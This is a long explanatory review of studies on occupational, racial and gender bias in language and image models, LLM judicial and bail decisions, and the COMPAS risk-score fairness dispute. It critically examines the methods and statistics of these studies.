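In June 2024 Guilbeault and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a model that then powered ChatGPT, to write 34,560 résumés for applicants in 54 occupations. Each prompt included one of 32 names, 16 female and 16 male. The male and female names were similar in popularity, ethnicity and apparent age.

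The résumés for women described applicants who were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. The researchers then asked the model to score these résumés, along with several thousand written without an assigned name, from 1 to 100. Older applicants received higher scores, and each additional year of age was worth 0.04 points more for men than for women, or 1.2 points more over 30 years. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men.

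Even small differences can matter if an employer interviews only the top few applicants. However, the model scored résumés it had written itself, so the test does not show how it would rank real ones.

Guilbeault and colleagues describe both Google Images and ChatGPT as amplifying bias. The search experiment compares people who saw occupational images with people who did not. The résumé test shows an age gap that is absent from the workforce as a whole. Neither shows amplification in the sense of a model being more biased than its training data, because OpenAI has not published the data behind GPT-4o mini.

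### From the Dolma corpus to OLMo's answers

The Allen Institute for AI publishes both its OLMo language models and the text used to train them, which allowed Thaler and colleagues to compare society, training data and model for 220 occupations. They used OLMo 7B, which was trained on Dolma, a pretraining corpus of about three trillion tokens.

For each occupation, researchers sampled 100,000 Dolma documents and counted gendered words, such as "she" or "uncle", in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85%. Compared with US labour statistics, the corpus under-represented women in most occupations.

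Thaler and colleagues then gave the base model openings such as "On a typical day, the engineer" and let it continue. They also tested two later versions of the model, one trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and a second that was then trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Together, the three models produced more than 3 million texts.

The study's stereotype score measures how far an occupation is from an even split between women and men:

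score = average over occupations of |women's share − 0.5|

An occupation with 25% women therefore scores 0.25, and so does one with 75%. The baseline is an even split, including for occupations where labour statistics show a large majority of men or women.

| | Stereotype score | Women's share compared with the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma corpus | 0.25 | |
| Base model | 0.35 | 8.5 points lower |
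| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | 10.5 points higher |
| After preference training | 0.25 | 27.1 points higher |

The corpus under-represented women, and the base model appeared to widen that gap. Supervised fine-tuning brought the model closer to labour statistics. Preference training then made it over-represent women in most occupations. The final model has the same stereotype score as the corpus, but the corpus's score comes from leaning towards men in most occupations and the model's from leaning towards women.

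For legal occupations, such as judge, lawyer and prosecutor, women's share was 8.6 points lower in the base model than in the corpus and 43.8 points higher after preference training. For construction, it was 7.3 points lower in the base model and only 10.0 points higher after preference training. Post-training raised women's share overall but left construction more strongly male than other work.

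Post-training data may explain part of this shift. In the supervised fine-tuning examples, 61% of the gendered associations were male, which is more balanced than in Dolma. In the preference data, the gender imbalance was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues did not retrain a model without these examples, so they could not confirm that the examples caused the shift.

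### How post-training changed a newer OLMo model

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) examined a newer model, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, before post-training and after each of its three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

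At each stage, the researchers asked for stories about a person with one of 15 occupations, with or without a university degree. The prompts did not state the person's gender. Another language model then classified the gender of the main character in the 9,600 stories. In a separate test with stated genders, it classified 90.5% of stories correctly.

The results are odds ratios, where the odds are the number of stories about women divided by the number about men. A ratio of 2 means these odds doubled. The last column of the table shows what each ratio would mean if 40 of every 100 stories by the base model were about women.

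| Training stage | Odds ratio compared with the base model | 95% interval | Stories about women per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 61 |
| Preference training | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 65 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 68 |

For all but the most male-dominated occupations, the models wrote about women more often than 2025 US labour statistics would suggest, and each stage widened this difference. The base model already over-represented women in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered for the study, whereas OLMo's earlier base model had under-represented them. The two studies used different models, training data and prompts, so it is unclear which of these reversed the direction, but a bias in one base model is still a poor guide to the bias in another.

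Occupations still differed greatly. Across all stages, the odds that a secretary was a woman were 8.21 times the odds for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were 0.006 times those for an artist. If half the artists were women, 89% of the secretaries and fewer than 1% of the carpenters would be women.

The fine-tuning data do not explain the overall shift. Female words were 7.7% more common than male ones, too small a surplus to account for it. Mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male, which would have pushed the model the other way.

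Post-training also changed how the model wrote about women and men when the prompt stated their gender. In the base model, stories about women were slightly more varied in content than stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Each post-training stage made stories about men more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Stories about women became only 0.27 standard deviations more varied after supervised fine-tuning, and after the later stages they were not significantly more varied than in the base model. Counting only how many women appear in the stories would miss this difference.

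These results partly support *Position*, which argues that developers often adjust a model's outputs without changing the associations behind them. Its example is DALL-E 2, an image generator that produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. Gadhia and colleagues cite similar findings on post-training, including a study of dialect bias in verdicts. In their own results, post-training greatly changed the number of women, but occupations remained strongly ordered from male to female.

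### When prompts and training captions differ

The apparent amplification in OLMo's base model depends on which part of the corpus its answers are compared with. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) showed how much this choice can matter for Stable Diffusion, whose training pictures and captions are public.

They generated pictures for 62 occupations with four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then selected training pictures whose captions mentioned the same occupation. A second model classified the gender of the people in both sets. For each occupation, the measure of amplification was:

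amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures, and T is the percentage in the training pictures. For engineers, T was 25% and G was 10%, an amplification of 15 points. Amplification averaged 12.57 points across occupations and prompts.

However, 59.5% of the training captions stated the person's gender, but the prompts never did. Caption writers were also more likely to mention gender when it was unusual for the job. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics stated their gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics.

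If 20 of 100 mechanics in the training pictures were women, about 6 women and 56 men would have captions that did not mention gender. Women would therefore make up only about 10% of the mechanics with gender-neutral captions. A model that reproduced that share exactly would seem to have halved the share of women. This is close to what happened with engineers, where women made up 10% of both the generated pictures and the training pictures with gender-neutral captions.

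The same word could also mean different things in the training captions and the prompts. Captions with the word "president" often referred to the head of a company or association, while the model usually generated images of national leaders from the prompt. To reduce such differences, Seshadri and colleagues selected captions that more closely resembled the prompts. They also tested the model using the training captions themselves as prompts.

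| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Short prompts, all captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Short prompts, captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Short prompts, captions most similar to them | 6.76 points |
| Short prompts, similar captions without gender words | 4.35 points |
| Training captions as prompts | 0.68 points |
| Training captions without gender words as prompts | 2.05 points |

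Matching the captions to the prompts removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification, and using identical text removed most of the rest. The figure of 0.68 somewhat understates the model's amplification, because many of those captions specified a gender, and the model showed that gender 98% of the time. The figure of 2.05 is a better measure of what the model does when the text doesn't specify a gender. Both figures were statistically distinguishable from zero.

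The 4.35 points of amplification that remained in the comparison with short prompts varied greatly by prompt. Amplification fell to 1.11 points with one prompt but was still 8.72 with "A portrait photo of". Seshadri and colleagues could not explain all of the remaining amplification. They also excluded occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training pictures and the other in the generated ones, so their averages do not cover every way a model can depart from its data.

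The study undermines the claim that training itself made the model exaggerate the pattern it learned, but people who use the model still receive skewed pictures. Most of them type short prompts, so the engineers they see will include a far smaller share of women than those in the full training collection.

### Whether the studies of text avoid this problem

Thaler and colleagues' comparison between Dolma and the base model has the same weakness. Their prompts were short and gender-neutral, while the Dolma sentences came from news reports, biographies, novels and many other kinds of text. If web writers mention gender more often when it is unusual for a job, as caption writers do, the corpus count will overstate women's share in male-dominated occupations. Some of the gendered words also refer to someone other than the worker, as "she" and "her" do in "she called her lawyer".

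Thaler and colleagues also counted different things in the two measurements: individual gendered words in the corpus, but whole texts in the model's answers, where they discarded any text that contained both male and female words. This can widen a gap even if the model copies the corpus perfectly. Suppose 30% of gendered words are female, and each text contains three gendered words that are independent of one another. Then 34.3% of texts contain only male words and 2.7% contain only female words. After the mixed texts are discarded, about 7% of the remaining texts are female.

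Real texts usually follow one person, so their gendered words tend to agree and the distortion should be much smaller. But the measured difference averaged only 8.5 points, less than the 12.57-point difference that mostly disappeared in the image study. Thaler and colleagues showed that the wording of their prompts and the settings for generating text had little effect on the result, but that does not establish that their prompts are comparable with Dolma's sentences. Their evidence that the base model amplified the bias in its data is therefore weak.

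In both OLMo studies, the base model received text to continue, while the later versions received instructions. Thaler and colleagues, for example, asked the later versions to describe a suitable person to hire. Some of the increase in women could therefore come from the change of prompt rather than from post-training.

Gadhia and colleagues' three post-trained versions allow a cleaner comparison, because all received the same instructions. From the first to the last, the odds that a story was about a woman rose by a factor of 3.14/2.31, or about 1.36. If 60 of 100 stories were about women after supervised fine-tuning, about 67 would be after reinforcement learning. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so even this smaller increase is less certain than the steady rise makes it appear. Gadhia and colleagues' comparison with labour statistics does not depend on captions or corpora, and in it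 women are heavily over-represented in most occupations.

An audit of a medical language model has more serious problems. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) examined ClinicalBERT, which was trained on notes from a Boston hospital. The audit inserted descriptions such as "Black male" or "White male" into 98 sentences from the notes and measured how likely the model was to fill a gap with words such as "refused" or "agreed".

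Soetan found 32 statistically significant differences from the model's predictions for white men. Of these, 21 (66%) ran in the opposite direction to the differences in the hospital notes. For example, "refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 7.8 times in notes about white patients. Yet the model gave the word a lower probability for Black women than for white men.

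The audit calls such contradictions bias amplification and concludes that the model created most of the bias itself. But a model that predicts "refused" less often for Black women has reversed the difference in the notes rather than enlarged it. The method also counts every contradiction equally, however small the differences involved. The word "agitated" appeared 4.6 times per 10,000 words for Black patients and 4.4 times for white patients, so a slight change in the notes could turn a contradiction into agreement.

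Chance could also account for much of the result. If the notes did not influence the direction of the model's predictions, about 16 of the 32 differences would contradict them. A count of 21 or more would occur about 5.5% of the time if the differences were independent, but they probably are not, because many involve the same words and sentences.

The hospital notes and test sentences in the audit differ even more than the captions and prompts in the image study. Soetan grouped the notes by the race in each patient's hospital record, but most sentences in a note do not mention race, while the test sentences stated it explicitly. ClinicalBERT could learn how "refused" relates to "Black female" only from notes that used such words, and the audit did not count those notes separately. The model also began as BERT, which was trained on general text before any hospital notes, so an association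 missing from the notes could have come from the general text.

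## Experiments in which language models decide legal cases

A model's answers are hard to compare with its training text because the two are rarely alike. Experiments on a trained model can avoid this problem by comparing its answers only with one another. A researcher gives the model two versions of a case that differ in one detail that should not matter legally, and checks whether the verdict or sentence changes.

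### What changing one detail can identify

Suppose a researcher gives a chatbot Hale's file and asks whether he should get parole, describing him first as white and then as Black. If the answer changes from release to refusal, his arrests and welding course cannot explain the change, because they are the same in both versions. Comparisons using real parole records are rarely this clean, because Black and white applicants also differ in age, offence and contact with police.

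The method cannot detect bias in the details that stay fixed. If police arrested Hale at 18 for something they would have overlooked in another neighbourhood, both versions of the file include that arrest. A model that refused everyone would also pass the test. *PROSE* (2026) uses the reverse test, with pairs of cases that differ in one element of the offence, so that the defendant is guilty in one and innocent in the other. A competent model should give different verdicts.

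Language models may also change their answers after even a trivial edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, the model changed its answer in 14.1%. Without the paraphrase test, the 14.9% would look like strong evidence of gender bias.

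They then re-examined 70 decision scenarios that earlier researchers had used to show discrimination by an older model, Claude 2.0. They tested two Llama 3.1 models, changing the gender, race or age in the scenarios in 14 ways. In the larger model, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. Yet none of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase of similar length.

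This null result is limited because the test compared the size of the changes, not their direction. Suppose a paraphrase turns 7 refusals into releases and 7 releases into refusals, while changing the person's race turns 14 releases into refusals. Both edits change 14 answers, but only the second lowers the release rate. Yang and colleagues did test direction using professional biographies, and found a clear gender bias. Making the subject female lowered the log-odds that a model would choose "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, although this rarely changed its final answer.

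An experiment of this kind can show that a model discriminates, but researchers would also need judges' decisions on the same pairs of cases to show that the model discriminates more than judges do.

### Sentencing in Chinese criminal cases

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) used the method on a large scale. They produced 177,100 versions of case facts from 1,100 Chinese judicial documents, covering 65 attributes with 161 possible values. Some attributes describe the defendant or victim, and others describe the judge, the prosecutor, the defence lawyer or the procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online.

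Each version contained a sentence such as "Defendant is female", and the rest of the case stayed the same. The researchers prompted the model to act as a judge proficient in Chinese law and to give any prison term in months. They left out cases where an attribute is legally relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They tested 16 models released between January 2024 and January 2025, 15 of them at a temperature of 0, which reduces randomness in the answers.

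The study has three measures:

- Inconsistency is the share of documents for which the model's output changes when an attribute changes.
- Bias is a consistent shift towards longer or shorter sentences for one value of an attribute.
- Imbalanced inaccuracy means that the model's sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another.

Suppose the real sentence is 150 months for both sexes, and a model gives men 100 months and women 200. The model is biased against women, but its inaccuracy is balanced, because it is wrong by 50 months for each group.

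To measure bias, Hu and colleagues fitted this regression for each attribute and model:

ln(sentence + 1) = γ + Σ α_j × Treated_j + Σ β_i × ID_i + ε

Treated_j is 1 if the case version has value j, such as a female defendant, and 0 otherwise. ID_i identifies the original document, so the regression compares versions of the same case. γ is the constant, and ε is the variation the other terms do not explain. The coefficient α_j is the effect of the changed detail. An α_j of 0.10 means that sentences are about 10.5% longer, which adds roughly six months to a five-year term.

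The next table converts the coefficients for defendants into percentages. It includes only effects that were significant at the 10% level and are listed by name in the study's appendix, so the counts are minimums.

| Defendant | Compared with | Models giving longer sentences | Models giving shorter sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Male | 6 (by 4% to 11%) | 2 (by 3%) |
| Ethnic minority | Han Chinese | 2 (by 2% to 4%) | 6 (by 6% to 13%) |
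| No savings | A million yuan saved | 1 (by 8%) | 7 (by 5% to 12%) |
| Foreign | Chinese | 5 (by 2% to 7%) | 1 (by 6%) |
| Gay or bisexual | Heterosexual | 4 (by 1% to 5%) | 1 (by 3%) |
| Registered in another province | Registered locally | 2 (by 1%) | 2 (by 2%) |

Most of the models that responded to ethnicity or wealth favoured the group usually considered disadvantaged. Most of the models listed in the appendix for gender treat women more harshly. This contradicts the study's main text, according to which models generally treat women more leniently where gender matters, as earlier research found for people. The listed effects of outside household registration are small and evenly divided, although according to the main text models tend to punish defendants with such registration more severely.

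Some of the largest effects came from details about the judge. One small model, LFM 7B, gave sentences about 40% shorter when the judge had no savings than when the judge had a million yuan. At least five other models gave sentences 6% to 12% longer when the judge had no savings. This pattern is hard to explain as a copy of real judges' prejudices, since judicial documents do not normally mention the judge's savings.

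The researchers allowed for 96 tests per model, so chance alone would produce about 10 significant results at the 10% level. The 15 models had between 12 and 39 significant attributes, and for 14 of them the number was too high to attribute to chance. Inconsistency ranged from 7.5% to 58.8% of documents, but Yang and colleagues' paraphrases suggest that some of it may have nothing to do with the attributes. Consistent shifts are better evidence of bias because random reactions to wording tend to cancel out across many cases. However, a model may also react consistently to a particular sentence for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

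#### Accuracy and bias

The models predicted sentence lengths poorly, with an average error of 65 months and an average percentage error of 219%. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100%, so many of the models' sentences must have been far too long.

Hu and colleagues found that more accurate models showed statistically significant bias on more attributes, and they suggest that models pick up existing inequities as they learn to predict real sentences. Less accurate models may also appear less biased if their answers are erratic, because this makes a consistent bias harder to detect. The study's evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and fairness depends heavily on one model, LFM 40B, which had the largest average error, the highest inconsistency and the fewest attributes with significant bias. In the published results for 15 models, the correlation between average error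 and the number of such attributes is about −0.70. Without LFM 40B it is −0.42, which is not statistically significant.

Model size, release date and country of origin made no significant difference to bias. This is a reason not to assume that larger or newer models are fairer. However, the release dates span only about a year and most of the models were small or medium-sized, so the result may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

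The study has real sentences to compare with the models', but it has no human baseline for bias. The judges decided each case once and did not sentence the same defendant again as a woman or as a member of an ethnic minority. The results therefore cannot show whether the models discriminated more than the judges would have.

### Dialect and other clues in a person's writing

Language models can treat people differently because of their dialect, even when no one's race is stated. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, later published in *Nature*, by giving models texts in African American English and standard American English. In one experiment, the models sentenced hypothetical defendants who had committed first-degree murder, and they chose the death penalty significantly more often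 when the defendant's statement was in African American English. They also matched speakers of that dialect with less prestigious jobs.

Larger models still showed the effect. Training on human feedback reduced openly racist statements but left the dialect bias, which widened the gap between the models' statements about Black people and their judgments of speakers of the dialect. A test that only names a defendant's race could therefore miss bias triggered by the defendant's dialect. Hofmann and colleagues did not test jurors or judges on the same statements, so the experiment cannot show that the models were more prejudiced than a court.

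The models date from 2023 or earlier, so it is important to repeat the experiments with newer ones. Two studies from 2026 use the same approach, but neither repeats the murder trial. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated the people who wrote tweets with equivalent meanings in the two dialects. Bias was stronger when a model was given both versions together than when it rated each one separately. A parole board that asked a model to rank several applicants could therefore get different results from one that asked about each applicant alone.

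*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on 35 pairs of texts with the same content in both dialects. The models gave about 144,000 answers to yes-or-no questions about the texts, such as whether a message was toxic. Both studies suggest that dialect bias persists in some tasks, but it is unclear whether current models would still choose harsher sentences for speakers of African American English.

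Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real writing instead of matched texts. They took 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose gender, ethnicity and other characteristics were on record. They gave Llama 3 and Qwen3 each conversation followed by a new question, as if the same user were asking it. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, government benefits, political facts and salaries, and the answers should not have depended on who was asking.

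Both models gave different answers to Black and white users, and to women and men, in all five areas. In some areas, the answers differed significantly on more than half the questions. The differences did not always disadvantage the same groups. The models recommended lower salaries for non-white users than for white users, but higher salaries for women than for men. On medical questions, they were more likely to tell Black users to seek care than white users.

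These percentages exaggerate how much a typical answer changes. Kearney and colleagues chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain, where a small influence can most easily change the answer. For the yes-or-no questions, their plots show average shifts by gender and ethnicity of roughly 0.1 log-odds or less, which would move a 50% chance of "yes" by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

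The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of language. People from different groups may discuss different subjects with a chatbot, so the models could have responded to the topic as well as the writing style. The test is still realistic, because ordinary users differ in both ways. It compares users only with one another, so it does not show whether a human adviser, such as a lawyer, would have treated the same people more evenly.

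### Custody, blame and gender

Models treated women more harshly in the Chinese sentencing study, but they do not do so on every legal question. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) asked four models how two divorcing Czech parents should divide their children's time. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. The researchers added one of nine problems, such as heavy drinking, to one parent's description and repeated each prompt 20 times. The next table shows the average percentage of the children's time that GPT-5 nano gave to the parent with the problem.

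| Parent's problem | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical depression | 47.5 | 48.8 | 47.9 | 44.7 |
| Intravenous drug use | 15.0 | 17.4 | 12.9 | 17.7 |
| Heavy drinking | 28.2 | 32.4 | 19.4 | 28.4 |
| Violence towards the other parent | 1.9 | 22.2 | 14.7 | 5.3 |
| Restrictive control over the children | 40.3 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 43.5 |

Eve received more time than Adam for at least eight of the nine problems, but the names did not cause all of this gap. When the problem was heavy drinking, Eve received 4 points more than Adam, but Parent2 received 9 points more than Parent1. In both versions, the second parent had taken parental leave and earned less. The model may have treated these facts as reasons to award more time, or as clues that Parent2 was the mother.

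The cases involving violence towards the other parent give stronger evidence that the names mattered. Eve received 20 points more than Adam, whereas Parent2 received 9 points less than Parent1. But the model's answers for a violent Eve varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 points across about 20 runs. Harašta and colleagues call their results exploratory and do not claim to establish causes.

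They also report that Czech courts gave sole custody to the mother in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012. These figures are background rather than a human baseline, because the families differed and no judge decided the Adam and Eve case.

*Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) also found results that favoured women, in everyday disputes that people had described online. Four models judged whether the person telling the story was to blame. All four blamed the storyteller less often when the storyteller was a woman, and more often when the other person in the dispute was a woman. This result is more consistent than the one for gender in Chinese sentencing. However, judgments about quarrels between friends or relatives are weak evidence of how a model would sentence a defendant.

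### Predicting bail decisions and rearrest

The experiments closest to a parole hearing ask models to predict release before trial or rearrest. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes a model trained on court records to predict what happens next in a case. It learns from the courts' past decisions, whether or not those decisions were right. Changing a defendant's race moved the predicted probabilities by an average of 0.09 percentage points. Changing the number of prior cases moved them by 0.32 percentage points, and defendants with many prior cases were less likely to be released without bail.

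The small racial effect is in the same direction as the disparities earlier research found in criminal courts, but this does not show whether the model's gap is larger or smaller than the courts'. The test also holds prior cases fixed, so it misses any effect of uneven policing on how many there are.

Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They turned records from COMPAS, the Florida risk tool, into short written profiles and asked three models whether each person would reoffend within two years. Each profile had two versions, one describing the person as white and the other as non-white. The table shows how often a model's prediction differed between the two versions.

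| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9% | 6.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.3% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.3% | 12.5% |

The first two rows cover 5,000 people each. The last row covers only 1,430 because that model, when run without reasoning, refused to answer for most of the profiles.

Reasoning removed some of the differences but created many more. In Qwen3-32B, it removed 143 and created 344. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern in data on income and credit. The overall gap between groups, however, changed by at most 3.5 points. It grew in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, shrank in four and stayed about the same in one. The gap can barely change despite many individual changes if some favour one group and some favour the other.

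The researchers made the models choose the most likely word at every step, which rules out random sampling as the cause. General sensitivity to wording could still be the cause, since a one-word edit early in a long chain of reasoning can change the conclusion whatever the word means. The results therefore show that reasoning made these predictions less stable when race changed, but they are weaker evidence that it made the models more hostile to one race.

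It may be possible to correct some of the bias in such reasoning. Zara Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, trained a small model to score each reasoning step for signs of stereotyping. For every case, a larger model produces several chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The answers then count as weighted votes:

weight of chain k = exp(r_k/τ) / Σ exp(r_j/τ)

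The fairness score r_k is the average of the scores for the steps in chain k, and the sum runs over all the chains. A small τ gives most of the weight to the fairest chains, while a large τ makes the votes nearly equal. In predictions from COMPAS records, the method reduced the gap in false positive rates between African American and white defendants by 25% to 75% without losing accuracy.

The scoring model learned from labels by GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human annotators on 75% of a sample of steps, while the humans agreed with each other on 88%. The scoring model can therefore miss bias that GPT-4o-mini does not recognise. Both this test and Pan and colleagues' use rearrest records and have no judges' predictions for comparison, so neither can show whether a language model would be more or less biased than a parole board.

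### Experiments with a human baseline

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an experiment that 31 US federal judges had already completed, which allowed a direct comparison. The experiment was a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, and it varied whether the defendant was described sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and was not influenced by sympathy for the defendant, which was legally irrelevant, but the judges were. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved more like GPT-4o.

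On this measure, the model was less biased than the judges. But the experiment tested one older model on one case and did not compare results by race or gender. Some people may also think that sympathy should influence a judge's decision, even when it is legally irrelevant.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) compared five models, including two versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human benchmarks for two biases. The models were less prone than people to the halo effect, in which a person's prestige influences other judgements about them. They were more prone than people to the virtuous victim effect, in which someone seems more moral because another person has wronged them.

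Neither experiment compares how models and judges respond to a defendant's race, gender or wealth. The evidence that models respond to these details comes mainly from studies that did not test humans for comparison. The studies that included humans examined other kinds of bias.

### Where criminal justice agencies use language models

Police in England and Wales already use or test language models for paperwork that can affect later decisions. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 policing tasks that language models could perform within five years. Many are already in trials. The tasks include summarising intelligence reports, transcribing and translating interviews, drafting witness statements and filling in risk assessment forms. Hertfordshire Constabulary has tested a tool that drafts witness statements in the standard police format.

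Mistakes in these tools' output can influence the people who decide guilt or parole, although the tools do not make those decisions. In an example from Calder and colleagues, a model adds content to a witness statement and makes a weak case look strong enough to charge. If nobody corrects the error, it could also reach the reports a parole board reads years later. The study's 15 tasks end at the charging decision, so they do not show how courts, prisons or parole boards use language models.

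Most experiments in which models act as judges therefore test a different use from the one these police forces are trying. A force that wants to use a model to produce witness statements would learn more from a test in which researchers give the model the same interview in two dialects and compare the resulting statements for added, missing or altered facts.

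## Reanalyses of the COMPAS risk scores

Few of the experiments with language models could compare predictions with what defendants did next. Researchers can do this for COMPAS because the news organisation ProPublica published the scores and later arrests of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The resulting argument has lasted ten years, and much of it depends on what each side measured.

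### ProPublica's finding and Northpointe's reply

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) scores people from 1 to 10 using a survey of more than 130 questions. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Race is not an input. The tool's maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula and the data behind it secret. Officials in Broward County usually complete the survey within a day of jailing someone. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so the results may not apply to parole applicants, who have already served time in prison.

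ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the journalists obtained scores for 18,610 people, kept the 11,757 scored before trial and searched public records for new arrests. They counted arrests within two years, excluding traffic tickets. Their main comparison covers 7,214 people and combines medium and high scores into one "higher risk" class.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
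|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate (rearrested) | 51% | 39% |
| Classed as higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those classed as higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. The false negative rate, which is the share of rearrested people whom the tool had classed as low risk, was much higher for white defendants. Angwin and colleagues illustrated this with two people arrested for petty theft. A Black 18-year-old woman with only juvenile misdemeanours scored 8, and a white 41-year-old man with convictions for armed robbery scored 3. Two years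 later she had no new charges, and he was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

Northpointe's reply relies on the last row of the table, which shows that police rearrested similar shares of Black and white defendants with a higher-risk label. A judge could therefore read the label in much the same way for either group. The company also said the tool's overall accuracy was similar for both. ProPublica answered that this was the perspective of the judges who use the scores, and that the scores look very different to a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 restatement of the dispute, concludes that both sides were right about what they measured.

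In the same table, the gap between Black and white defendants was 12 percentage points in rearrests and 24 points in higher-risk labels from COMPAS, a doubling that neither side emphasised. It results from the threshold that sorts defendants into two classes. Across all defendants, police rearrested 61% of those in the higher-risk class and 31% of those in the low-risk class. If COMPAS had reported those percentages instead of the labels, the average forecast would have been 49% for Black defendants and 42% for white defendants, a gap of 7 points, smaller than the gap in rearrests. The doubling does not strictly measure bias amplification, because the rearrests happened after the scoring and nobody outside the company has seen the data used to build the tool.

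### An error in ProPublica's files

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's journalists had selected people inconsistently. They collected records up to 1 April 2016, so they had less than two years of follow-up for anyone scored after 1 April 2014. They dropped such people if they had no new arrest but kept 998 who had been rearrested. This raised the two-year rearrest rate in the file from 36.2% to 45.1%.

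| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Rearrested, among those classed as higher risk | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

Correcting the error barely changed the false negative rates and did not change the false positive rates, which depend only on people who were not rearrested, because the file had included the right people in that group. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's looks slightly weaker, because the difference in rearrest rates between the groups among higher-risk people grows from 4 percentage points to 6. Northpointe had used the same files for its reply and also missed the error, as did many researchers who later tested fairness methods on them.

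### Why both kinds of equality are out of reach

Suppose police rearrest 400 of 1,000 people in group A and 500 of 1,000 in group B. In each group, a tool labels as high risk 60% of the people who are later rearrested, and 60% of the people it labels high risk are later rearrested.

In group A, the tool correctly labels 240 people high-risk. They have to be 60% of its high-risk labels, so it labels 400 people high-risk in total, 160 of them wrongly. In group B, it correctly labels 300 people high-risk and labels 500 in total, 200 of them wrongly. Group A has 600 people without a rearrest, so its false positive rate is 160 out of 600, or 27%. Group B has only 500, so its rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%.

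A developer cannot equalize the groups' false positive rates without creating another disparity. Raising group A's rate to 40% would mean wrongly labeling 240 of its members high-risk, and only half of the group's high-risk labels would then be followed by a rearrest. Lowering group B's rate to 27%, while keeping 60% of its high-risk labels correct, would allow only 200 correct labels. The tool would then miss 60% of the people rearrested in group B, compared with 40% in group A.

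Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), expressed this as an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV is the share of high-risk labels followed by a rearrest. If PPV and FNR are equal across groups but p differs, FPR must differ too. Putting ProPublica's original figures into the formula gives the false positive rates in its table, 45% and 23%. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes exceptions when base rates are equal or the tool never makes a false positive.

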